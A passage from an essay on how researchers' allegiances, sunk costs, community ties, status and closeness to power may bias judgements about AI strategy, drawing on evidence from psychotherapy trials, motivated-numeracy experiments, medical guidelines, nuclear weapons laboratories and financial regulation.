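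A 1999 analysis by Lester Luborsky and colleagues found that researcher allegiance explained 69% of the variance in psychotherapy outcomes. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) still cited that figure when they called allegiance a largely uncontrolled "wild card". Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. That correlation explains about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the older figure, though it is still a moderate effect by the standards of the field. They also found that the correlation varied with the meta-analysts' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

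The cause of this correlation is in dispute. Researchers who prefer a therapy may tilt the trial towards it, for example by training its therapists better or by leaving disappointing results unpublished. Or they may prefer it because it works better, in which case the correlation reflects good judgement. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues warn that much of the research on non-financial interests in medicine is open to this kind of reverse causation.

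In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested the second explanation, that researchers merely prefer the treatments that work better. They looked only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that appear to work equally well for post-traumatic stress disorder. If the explanation were right, researchers' preferences should not predict the results of these comparisons. In 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results. This is good evidence against the explanation, but it comes from a small set of trials of one family of therapies.

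Allegiance also seems to matter more for inventors. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with ordinary care or no treatment. The odds ratio in the therapy's favour was on average 1.31 times as large when a member of the research team had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised its therapists. It was 2.39 times as large when the same person had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised its therapists, though the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.99). For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common therapy in the sample, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

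In trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as designed, allegiance had no visible effect (0.99), compared with 1.54 in trials that didn't check. The margins of error overlap, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits an earlier analysis of 79 comparisons, described in *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, in which allegiance predicted results more strongly in trials with weaker methods. This may be because enthusiasts deliver the therapy they like with care and the rival therapy without much conviction.

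An AI researcher could easily do the same without noticing. She might spend three months tuning her own method for detecting deception in models, run a rival method for an afternoon with its default settings, and honestly report that hers did better.

### Giving up a position

If leading scientists defend the positions they built their careers on, their fields might change once they are gone. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and everyone else published markedly more. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 deaths, the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6%. Newcomers to the field drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

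Azoulay and colleagues infer that stars tend to hold on to their leading position "a bit too long", but they don't show that the stars held on to false beliefs. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star, however the star would have replied, perhaps because the star's circle controlled grants and journals or because they doubted that they could compete with someone so good. The study is better evidence about how a prominent person's investment affects other people than about how it affects her own judgement.

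Scientists do change their minds about their own work, but mostly in private. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, surveyed 316 scientists, of whom 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. Only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough of their doubts, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention for going public to be worthwhile, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors and 24% worried about how people would see it. Some of these reasons are reputational, but the most common one is a decent scientific reason for caution, though it could also serve as an excuse. The survey recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

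They also invited psychologists to explain publicly how their own mistakes had led them to lose confidence in a finding, and published 13 statements. One came from Richard Lucas, who had studied which situations extraverts enjoy. He and his co-author had excluded some participants who appeared to have misread the instructions. He still finds the reason for excluding them compelling. But he admits, in an example of the selective scrutiny Kunda described, that he and his co-author would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted.

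Some researchers lost fairly little by confessing. Julia Strand discovered that a programming error had produced her main result. The journal let her publish a corrected article and left the original in place with a link to the corrected version. Contributors to the project also got a publication, a small reward that may have attracted people whose mistakes were not too painful to admit.

### What people in AI have invested

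Some approaches to alignment are older than large language models. In the 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, including how a program could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Someone who has spent ten years on such questions has rare skills, and the results may apply to future systems that look nothing like today's. Those are sound reasons to continue, unlike the wish not to have wasted those years. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. It kept its public position that the danger is extreme.

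An engineer who has built her career on scaling, the practice of improving models by training larger ones on more data, has a different investment. She may know how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, a skill few other jobs would use as well. While companies want ever larger runs, she has a good reason to stay, so her choice of job is almost no evidence of whether sunk costs influence her. Her forecasts might be better evidence, because the students in the airline experiment became more optimistic about the plane once they had money in it, and she could similarly come to overestimate what the next tenfold increase in computing power will bring.

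Sceptics who have published the claim that language models are a dead end have a position to defend, but "dead end" is ambiguous. It can mean that the models will soon stop improving, that they will never match people in every respect, or that they will need some additional component to do so. A sceptic can retreat from the first claim to the last without announcing a change of mind. François Chollet had less room to retreat because in 2019 he had published ARC, a test of abstract puzzles on which language models long did badly. In June 2024 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years. That December, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the test, he called the result a genuine breakthrough. This was a partial concession, since he argued that o3 was doing something earlier language models couldn't. The result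 also brought his test a great deal of attention, so conceding probably did him little harm.

Forecasts of doom are awkward to retract. Someone who predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, without saying when, can always answer that it hasn't happened yet. Giving a date makes the forecast easier to test and embarrassment more likely. An official who has persuaded her government to rely on testing models before release has a similar stake in believing that the tests detect the dangers that matter. Research on cognitive dissonance suggests that public commitment may also strengthen private belief, and eventually these people may have no doubts left to conceal.

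### Three public reversals

Public reversals are a skewed sample, because people are more likely to announce a change of mind when they can bear the consequences. Three reversals from 2025 still show how much those consequences can vary, even excluding resignations from AI companies.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside models, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to label. In July 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of them. In March 2025 it reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that they were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. The team said it would give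 fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still considered them useful for some purposes. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once hoped for was probably dead.

With that reversal, the team lost some of the value of its specialised knowledge, and presumably some pride. But its members kept their jobs, their models and most of their skills, so their retraining cost, as defined in the worked example, was much closer to 0 than to 3. A theorist whose skills fit only one agenda would lose far more by reaching the same conclusion.

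*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, has AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone a few years later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now tended to say around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He added that his group's estimates had already been later than 2027 when they published. The revision put him at odds with the year in his title, and in January 2026 the *Guardian* ran a story about a leading expert pushing back his date for the possible destruction of humanity. But a forecaster gains credibility by updating in public, and he could keep his belief in the danger and his work on it. A forecaster who concluded that there was no serious danger would have to give up much more.

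Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, changed his mind about strategy. When he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company said it would take a "straight shot" at building a safe superintelligence and release no other products first. In November 2025 he told Patel that he now attached more importance to deploying AI gradually and letting people see it, although he did not abandon the original plan outright. In the same interview he said that an age of scaling, which ran from about 2020 to 2025, was giving way to an age of research, even though his reputation rests partly on the success of scaling.

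He seems to have lost little by making these statements. His company had less computing power than its largest competitors, so it stood to gain if investors and recruits came to believe that ideas now mattered more than size. This doesn't show why he changed his mind, and he may well be right. But changing one's mind can be as convenient as refusing to, so it doesn't prove that the speaker has nothing at stake.

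## Belonging to a community that holds a view

None of those three reversals made anyone an outsider in the community they worked in. Kokotajlo changed a forecast date, but he still shares his collaborators' belief in serious danger. The hypothetical safety researcher would have more to lose. If she concluded that frontier work does harm, she would disagree with most of the people she has lunch with, and some of them might take it personally.

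In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who work on AI risk quite often share houses and date one another. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers lived in the same house as its executive director, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. The disclosure doesn't show that these ties affected anyone's judgement, but it does show how much of a person's private life can depend on people with a stake in the same question. If our researcher lives in a house like that, changing her mind could mean moving out. She would also lose a flattering view of herself as one of the careful people, which her friends' respect helps her keep.

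### How a belief becomes a badge

People can hold most factual beliefs without social consequences. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues point out that Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. But opposing answers to a factual question can come to signal loyalty to competing groups, as happened with climate change. Members then have a reason to give their group's answer whether or not it is true. Identity-protective reasoning is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group that holds the belief.

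An ordinary citizen has more to lose from disagreeing with her friends about the climate than from being wrong about it. A false belief harms her only if it leads to a worse policy, and the chance that her own opinion changes policy is close to zero. But if she gives an answer that her friends think disgraceful, she may lose their trust or even her job. It therefore makes sense for each person to conform, though the result is bad for everyone if they all do.

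People who work on AI have more influence over it than most people do. A researcher who decides whether a model is safe to release, or an official who drafts a law, can do real damage by being wrong, which should make them more careful. But on the big strategic questions, even their opinions usually have little effect. Their friends will react to those opinions within a week, while events may take decades to prove them wrong.

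This applies to every camp. Employees of a frontier company often share the belief that the world is better off with their company in the lead, and one who doubts it is questioning the value of her colleagues' work. If a member of the AI safety community decides that the danger is slight, old friends may suspect that the companies offered her something. Many accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have marked their membership by putting "e/acc" after their names on social media. One who starts to worry about catastrophe may be called a doomer. A sceptic who admits that a new model impressed her may hear from other sceptics that she has fallen for the marketing.

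One sign that a belief marks membership of a group is that the people who hold it also tend to share other beliefs that have no logical connection to it. For example, doubting that language models can reason is no reason to believe a high estimate of the water that data centres use. If the same people hold both beliefs, loyalty to the group may explain it, though they may also just read the same newsletters.

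### The experiment on motivated numeracy

Kahan and colleagues wanted to know whether people disagree about such questions because they reason badly, or because they reason well in the service of their group. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using it. They then showed each person a table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some people the table was about a new skin cream. For others it was about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a later study of the same problem, gives these figures:

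| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban, or 75%, and in 107 of 128 without one, or 84%, so the numbers in the table support the ban. At a glance the ban seems to fail, because more cities had one and crime therefore increased in far more of them. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the same numbers counted against the ban.

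The problem is hard, and 59% of people got it wrong. In the skin cream version, only people in about the top tenth for numeracy did well, with 75% of them answering correctly. In the handgun version, only 57% of that group answered correctly, and mistakes depended on politics. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their political side than when it went against it. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues inferred that highly numerate people did the full calculation when the quick answer went against their side, and otherwise accepted the quick answer.

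If that were right, it would be worrying for AI strategy, since nearly everyone involved is good with numbers. But the difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the estimate is imprecise.

### Prior beliefs and the replications

A Democrat who has read several studies in which gun laws reduced crime may misread a table in which they increased it because she doesn't want the result to be true, because she has grounds to think it unlikely, or both. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments can't separate these two causes. The experimenter decides at random whether a result suits a person's politics, but this also changes other things that affect reasoning, such as whether the result fits what the person already believed. Prior beliefs shouldn't affect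 answers about what the table shows, as opposed to whether it is right, but someone who can't do the calculation may guess from what she knows about guns.

Later experiments confirmed only part of the 2017 result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 Americans on five topics, including gun control and immigration, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the sample was representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Adjusting for what they already believed about the topic only reduced the gap to 8.1 points. But the gap was no larger among more numerate people, who did better whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, it was 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 among the more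 numerate half. This reversed the original pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found an ideological bias, but it was no bigger among the more numerate. The bias doesn't appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues report that most of the bias on a question about Muslim prayer rooms went away when they printed percentages next to the raw numbers. Explaining how to do the calculation helped only slightly.

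The evidence supports a modest group bias that prior beliefs don't fully explain, and gives little reason to think that clever people are more prone to it. It is probably a weaker guide to the size of the effect in a workplace. The effect could be larger there, because nobody the participants knew would see their answers, so they didn't risk losing friends over them. It could also be smaller, because the participants were amateurs who spent a few minutes on a problem that didn't matter to them, and professionals may take more care. The finding about percentages offers little reassurance about AI strategy, because nobody can give the percentage by which a careful company at the frontier reduces the risk of catastrophe.

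### Cognitive dissonance and the flood that never came

The idea that public commitment strengthens private belief comes from psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed in the 1950s. In this theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done, and they often relieve it by changing a belief. An employee who suspects that her company does harm would find it easier to think better of the company than to resign. Two well-known pieces of evidence for the theory now look weaker.

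In one cognitive dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some feel free to refuse and others don't. Those with no choice have an excuse, so they should feel little dissonance and have little need to change their minds. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and 19 countries. Compared with people who wrote about something neutral, those who wrote against their opinion moved towards the view in their essay. But they moved about as much whether or not they had felt free to refuse, which contradicts the main prediction.

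The shift itself still appears, though dissonance may not cause it. People who have to think of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing, or they may tell the experimenter what they think he wants to hear. If the shift is real, it would affect an employee whose manager asks her to draft the case for releasing a model as much as one who volunteers. It would also affect a campaigner who spends her days writing leaflets that call the companies reckless.

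The other piece of evidence is the story of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and in 1954 told a small group of followers that a flood was coming and that flying saucers would rescue them. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that when no flood came, the group believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went back to the archives and concluded that Martin recanted, the group broke up and the attempts to convert people stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group. According to an article carried by the history site Bunk, Riecken quickly gained high status in it, and members knew him as "Brother Henry".

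Kelly's is one scholar's reading, and other historians may dispute parts of it. But the old version of the story is no longer safe evidence against AI forecasters whose predicted dates pass, or against sceptics who call a technology a "dead end" while it keeps improving. Some of them may well hold their views more firmly afterwards, but the evidence for that has to come from what they then say and do. Kokotajlo, for one, published a later date.

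### Radiologists and heart surgeons

Professions can hold views too, and medicine offers unusually clear examples because doctors write their recommendations down. In the 2000s, doctors disagreed about whether healthy women in their forties should have routine mammograms. Screening finds some cancers early, but at that age it also produces many false alarms. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Norris et al., 2012) examined twelve guidelines published between 2005 and 2011, with 178 physician authors. Eight recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. The four that didn't recommend it had no radiologist authors. If the five panels with radiologists had been picked at random from the twelve, there would have been about a 7% chance that all five were among those recommending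 screening.

That evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the confidence interval for the estimated odds ratio of about 6 included no effect. Two other results were clearer. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors of guidelines that recommended routine screening, compared with 90% of the authors of guidelines that did not. Guidelines were also more likely to recommend screening when their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

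The figures don't show that loyalty caused the recommendations. Radiologists also earn money from mammograms, know a great deal about them, and meet women whose cancers a scan caught in time, while a family doctor may see more of the anxiety after a false alarm. The figures also don't show which side was right. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, advised against routine screening for women in their forties. In 2024 it began to recommend a mammogram every two years from age 40.

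The cardiologists and surgeons of the EXCEL trial interpreted the same results differently. The trial compared stents with bypass surgery in 1,905 patients. After five years, 13.0% of those with stents had died, compared with 9.9% of those who had surgery. The trial's main measure combined deaths, strokes and heart attacks, and the difference (22.0% with stents, 19.2% with surgery) wasn't statistically significant. The published paper emphasised this measure and concluded that the treatments did not differ significantly. The chair of the surgical committee removed his name from the paper, and the European association of heart surgeons withdrew its support for the guideline it had written jointly with the cardiologists.

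Both sides had reasonable arguments. The investigators could argue that they had chosen the main measure in advance and that most of the extra deaths were not from heart disease, while the surgeons could reply that death matters to patients whatever its cause. A 2021 analysis that combined EXCEL with three similar trials found that 11.2% of stent patients and 10.2% of surgical patients had died within five years, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests the surgeons were somewhat too alarmed, but it doesn't excuse playing down the deaths in the first paper.

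AI strategy has similar divisions between professions. A security specialist, an economist and a machine-learning engineer may each recommend a remedy from their own field. As with the radiologists, these recommendations partly reflect knowledge.

### Livermore

These medical cases show which views people came to hold, but not how they became comfortable with them. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned for a nuclear weapons freeze, studied that question in the late 1980s at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear warheads. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes scientists who were neither callous nor especially hawkish. Many were liberals, and quite a few went to church. They had often chosen Livermore for its interesting physics and good equipment, or to avoid the competition for academic jobs, without thinking very hard about the bomb.

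They came to believe that the warheads existed so that nobody would use them, and that designing a better one therefore helped to prevent a war. This gave the community an answer to moral questions, so nobody had to forbid them. Gusterson traces how life at the laboratory made the belief more convincing. A newcomer went through a long investigation to get a security clearance. After that he couldn't talk about his work at home, so he could discuss it properly only with colleagues who had already come to terms with doing it. Later he might help to design a device and watch it explode under the Nevada desert. A successful test raised his standing. He had also seen a weapon work as he predicted, and Gusterson argues that this made it easier to trust in deterrence as a whole.

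Gusterson studied antinuclear activists, his own side, in much the same way. They also learned from one another what to feel, mainly fear, and their meetings and protests sustained that fear. He doesn't conclude that either group was wrong about the bomb.

The comparison with frontier companies is imperfect, because their staff can discuss published models with anyone and they hear the public argument about AI. But they too sign confidentiality agreements and work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that people with access to secret information eventually stop listening to anybody without a clearance, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. A researcher who has used an unreleased model could easily come to treat outside critics the same way.

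### Friends at the companies

Friendship can affect which strategies a group is willing to discuss. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace, who studies the future of AI, was puzzled that people in her own community who thought AI might kill everyone had spent years on hugely ambitious technical plans but dismissed trying to slow AI down almost without discussion. One reason she had heard was that slowing AI down would mean "defecting" against AI researchers, who were good friends of the AI safety community and whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously.

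This reason combines a feeling that one shouldn't campaign against friends' work with a prediction that angry researchers would ignore safety advice. Grace replies that asking for caution is hardly a betrayal, since the researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either and many of them share the worry. The median respondent in a survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10%. If the real fear is retaliation, she argues, people should say so, because the word "defection" makes the cautious side sound dishonourable. She also asks who "we" are in these arguments, since other people could campaign even if doing so would spoil the AI safety community's friendships.

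That last point offers a rough way to separate the feeling from the calculation. Someone worried only about lost influence should have been glad to see strangers campaign for a slowdown, at least if nobody would blame the community for it, so someone who had never considered the strangers was perhaps thinking mostly about friends. Grace doesn't claim to have measured this. She says she saw one corner of a large community, and she lists other motives, including how interesting the project is and the hope of living to enjoy what advanced AI might bring.

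By 2025 the pressure in parts of that community may have run the other way. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that looks for ways to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he observed that radical activism had become popular on LessWrong, a forum where much of the community debates. He used "radicals" for people who seek drastic restrictions and "moderates" for people like himself, who look for cheap precautions that companies might adopt. He agreed that moderates can become too friendly to the companies. But he argued that their work also improves their judgement, because they have to persuade company staff who know the subject and will notice a bad argument, while radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who won't.

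In the comments on Shlegeris's post, one reader objected that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm, and suspected that this is the main force behind regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The reader attributed this to cognitive dissonance. The evidence for that theory has weakened, but the observation could be true without it. A possible answer is that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who aren't the ones doing harm, if anyone is. Another reader pointed out that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist. Moderates may get better feedback only because they ask easier questions, such as which precautions are cheap, rather than how the world should govern AI.

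Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for about two decades, gave the harshest reply. He argued that moderates become moderates by believing things that sound reasonable to their friends, and he cited Open Philanthropy forecasts that put human-level AI around 2050. This is an allegation about motives, and a forecast that now looks too late doesn't prove it. Others in the thread answered that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods. Another reader complained that "radical" is a word for outsiders, and that stopping AI would hardly seem radical to someone who expected AI to kill them.

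Shlegeris limited his claim to people who work with companies from outside, and he thinks that jobs inside carry substantial risks for one's judgement. Leo Gao, who has done safety research at OpenAI, agrees. In notes on LessWrong, he describes the thinking of safety researchers at the companies as "extremely distorted". He says they have an incentive to do research that also improves products, and not to think too hard about how a method that works today might fail later. In his view, they overrate what people inside know, underrate work done elsewhere, and tend to assume that it is good if their company wins. He adds that they get used to justifying their work by the small changes it makes to something big, and stop considering more ambitious projects.

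As evidence, Gao says that typical company staff often underestimate both how fast capabilities will improve and how alarming alignment failures will be. Wanting to think well of their employer would explain the second error, but the first is harder to explain that way, and a reader replied that plenty of people elsewhere make it too. Gao also didn't systematically compare insiders' and outsiders' forecasts.

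Gao's testimony carries some weight because he is criticising his own colleagues. But he belongs to two communities, and one reader noted that such criticism is just what the LessWrong audience likes to hear. Gao thinks the forum has distortions too, roughly in the opposite direction, though he considers it much saner. He advises spending time in both communities and trying to correct for the distortions of each. A reader objected that the midpoint between two groups isn't especially likely to be true, and that people can nearly always define the extremes so that their own view falls in the middle. In another discussion on the forum, a defender of safety work at the companies said that people who can't keep disagreeing with the company while they work there shouldn't take the job.

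### What communities know

A community is also where people learn things and find out they are wrong. Our researcher's colleagues know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, and she would be silly to ignore them only because she likes them. When she agrees with them, she may just be using good evidence.

Agreement within a community is better evidence the more independently its members reached their opinions. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each of them copies one of the same three people, in roughly equal numbers, the majority will be right only when at least two of those three are, which happens about 65% of the time. A member who hears the same opinion from a hundred friends can't easily tell how independently they reached it. The AI safety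 community, the accelerationists and the sceptics all have a few writers whom everybody reads, and company staff hear the same internal presentations.

Communities also catch some kinds of error better than others. In the argument over moderates, Yudkowsky wrote that a risk report by Joe Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Readers replied that the 80% was the report's estimate of the chance that there would be strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and he accepted the correction. Shlegeris was right that an informed and unfriendly audience is valuable. But the discussion did not settle Yudkowsky's larger charge, that a wish to seem moderate had spoiled the forecasts. Some readers thought the mistake in the forecasts had been obvious all along, and others thought it was obvious only in hindsight.

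Careful checking of details can keep a group away from the larger question. One participant described how this happens. Somebody argues that superintelligent AI could lead to extinction, and a listener who is used to precise technical claims finds a step that isn't quite right. The speaker thinks the flaw doesn't affect the conclusion, but fixing every such flaw would take years. The listener decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject and goes back to a problem that can be solved. The same could happen to an outsider who tells company staff that their whole strategy is mistaken, or to an engineer who defends that strategy to a room of activists.

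The error in EXCEL came to light differently, through the objection of a surgeon who had worked on the trial and knew its data. He belonged to another profession, though, and didn't depend on the cardiologists for his standing. The closest equivalent in AI would be someone who can examine a company's unreleased models but whose friends and next job are elsewhere.

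## Status and closeness to power

The surgeon who took his name off the EXCEL paper also gave up his say in how the trial's leaders presented it. People who work on AI face a similar choice when they disagree with a company or government that listens to them. They can object in public, after which it may stop listening, or object in private, in which case the public may never learn that they disagreed. They usually enjoy being listened to, so they have a personal stake in the strategic question of which option does more good.

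### Status, access and power

Status is esteem from other people. Access is being heard by the people who make decisions, and power is being able to make those decisions. The three often come together. For example, a famous scientist may advise a minister and later run an agency. But a person can want one without the others.

Status, access to powerful people and control over a decision are different stakes, and a person may care about one much more than the others. A critic of AI companies who wants status might love full lecture halls but turn down a place on a government advisory board because the papers are long and nobody would hear about it. Edward House, an adviser to President Woodrow Wilson, preferred access. Wilson offered him almost any post in his first cabinet, but House wrote in his diary that he would rather advise on matters in general than be tied to a department. A civil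 servant who drafts an AI law may care only about deciding how large a model must be before the law applies to it, and not mind that nobody outside her office knows her name.

Wanting status, access or power can pull judgement in different directions. Someone who wants status has a stake in holding views her audience admires, which may be alarming ones. Someone who wants access has a stake in views that decision-makers will tolerate, and someone who wants power has a stake in believing that she should make the decision.

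### The word "doomer"

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of Silicon Valley, has held hour-long conversations with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends or acquaintances, about what they expect from AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, she said that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Accelerationists use it for people who want to slow AI down or regulate it, casting them as timid pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Sun also said that provocation can bring esteem, and gave as examples two startups, Mechanize, which says it wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything".

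She thinks the label matters mainly because it affects where young people choose to work. Skilled people are scarce, and if caution looks embarrassing, some who would have gone into safety will build products instead. But she thinks the stigma exists mostly among investors and startups, and is weaker at the frontier companies, where many employees are "doomers" themselves. She also thinks technical safety work is partly protected from the stigma. It has its own organisations and funding, most capability researchers want their models to be aligned, and misaligned models are hard to sell. Warnings from eminent researchers such as Hinton also give it prestige.

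Sun worries more about policy, academia and journalism, where people who take AI seriously have less financial backing and fewer colleagues who support them. Journalists who believe in extinction risk may face mockery from colleagues for falling for AI companies' hype. Senior media people have told her that reporters on one AI journalism fellowship are shills for Anthropic or some billionaire.

The same opinion can raise a person's status in one workplace and lower it in another. A researcher on a company's safety team can win respect by taking the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, while a reporter may lose respect for it. If either of them changes jobs and their estimate of the danger moves towards that of their new colleagues within a few months, they should ask whether anything they learned in that time justifies the change.

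These are one journalist's off-the-record conversations, partly with her friends, and nobody else can check them or count how many people said what. They support some of her claims better than others. She says young workers told her they had joined AI companies for fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" without a share in AI, but that is mainly a financial motive. She doesn't describe anyone who turned down safety work because of the word "doomer", and she inferred that effect, though plausible, from the culture around her.

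### Cultural capture

Companies gain access to officials because officials need experts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from those who have it, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. This can lead to regulatory capture. In the traditional account of capture, officials favour the industry for material reasons, such as the hope of a well-paid job later.

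James Kwak, a law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that an industry can get the same result from officials who gain nothing. He wanted to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. His explanation, which he calls cultural capture, is that regulators come to share the industry's view of the world through three mechanisms.

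The first is group identification. In experiments, people trust and favour members of their own group even when the experimenter formed the groups at random. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive mistook an employee of the agency that regulated the bank for one of the visitors, and the employee corrected him by saying, "No, I'm one of you."

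People also defer to those with high status, even when that status is irrelevant. In one experiment, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Bankers were rich and glamorous, and famous economists supported the bankers' theories. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had some reason to trust a Nobel laureate who could, but believing in the latest theory also made the official look sophisticated.

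Finally, people find it harder to act against someone they know and will meet again. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a 2009 meeting with senior Treasury officials flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to them. Waldman concluded he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting, where the only material benefit was cookies. Banks had many more chances to build such relationships than consumer groups did. The head of one financial regulator said over 90% of its 475 meetings in five months were probably with large institutions or corporations.

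These influences are strongest when an official has to choose between complicated theories that are hard to compare, and so relies on people she trusts. AI policy involves many such choices. But any group that gets close enough to officials could influence them in these ways. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to join wanting to protect the environment. An AI official who came from the AI safety community, and still socializes with its members, could absorb its forecasts just as bank regulators absorbed the bankers' theories.

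Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because many people with no banker friends also found the case for free financial markets convincing. Kwak (2016) writes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture determined what an agency did, since every regulatory decision has several sufficient explanations and data on officials' social lives are hard to find. The experiments show that each mechanism exists, but not that any of them changed a particular banking rule.

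The most direct evidence on AI comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 sets of policy experts in early 2024. They showed the experts a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Experts cited agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, and status in seven. One expert said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives dismiss outside experts as outdated and claim that only people who build AI understand it. Some also described lobbyists and executives using personal relationships.

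But no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says they did with finance, and most didn't think the AI industry had captured American AI policy. The study therefore gives some support to two of Kwak's three mechanisms. It measures experts' opinions, though, and the experts had stakes too. None of those invited worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and several belonged to think tanks and advocacy groups that compete with such companies for officials' attention.

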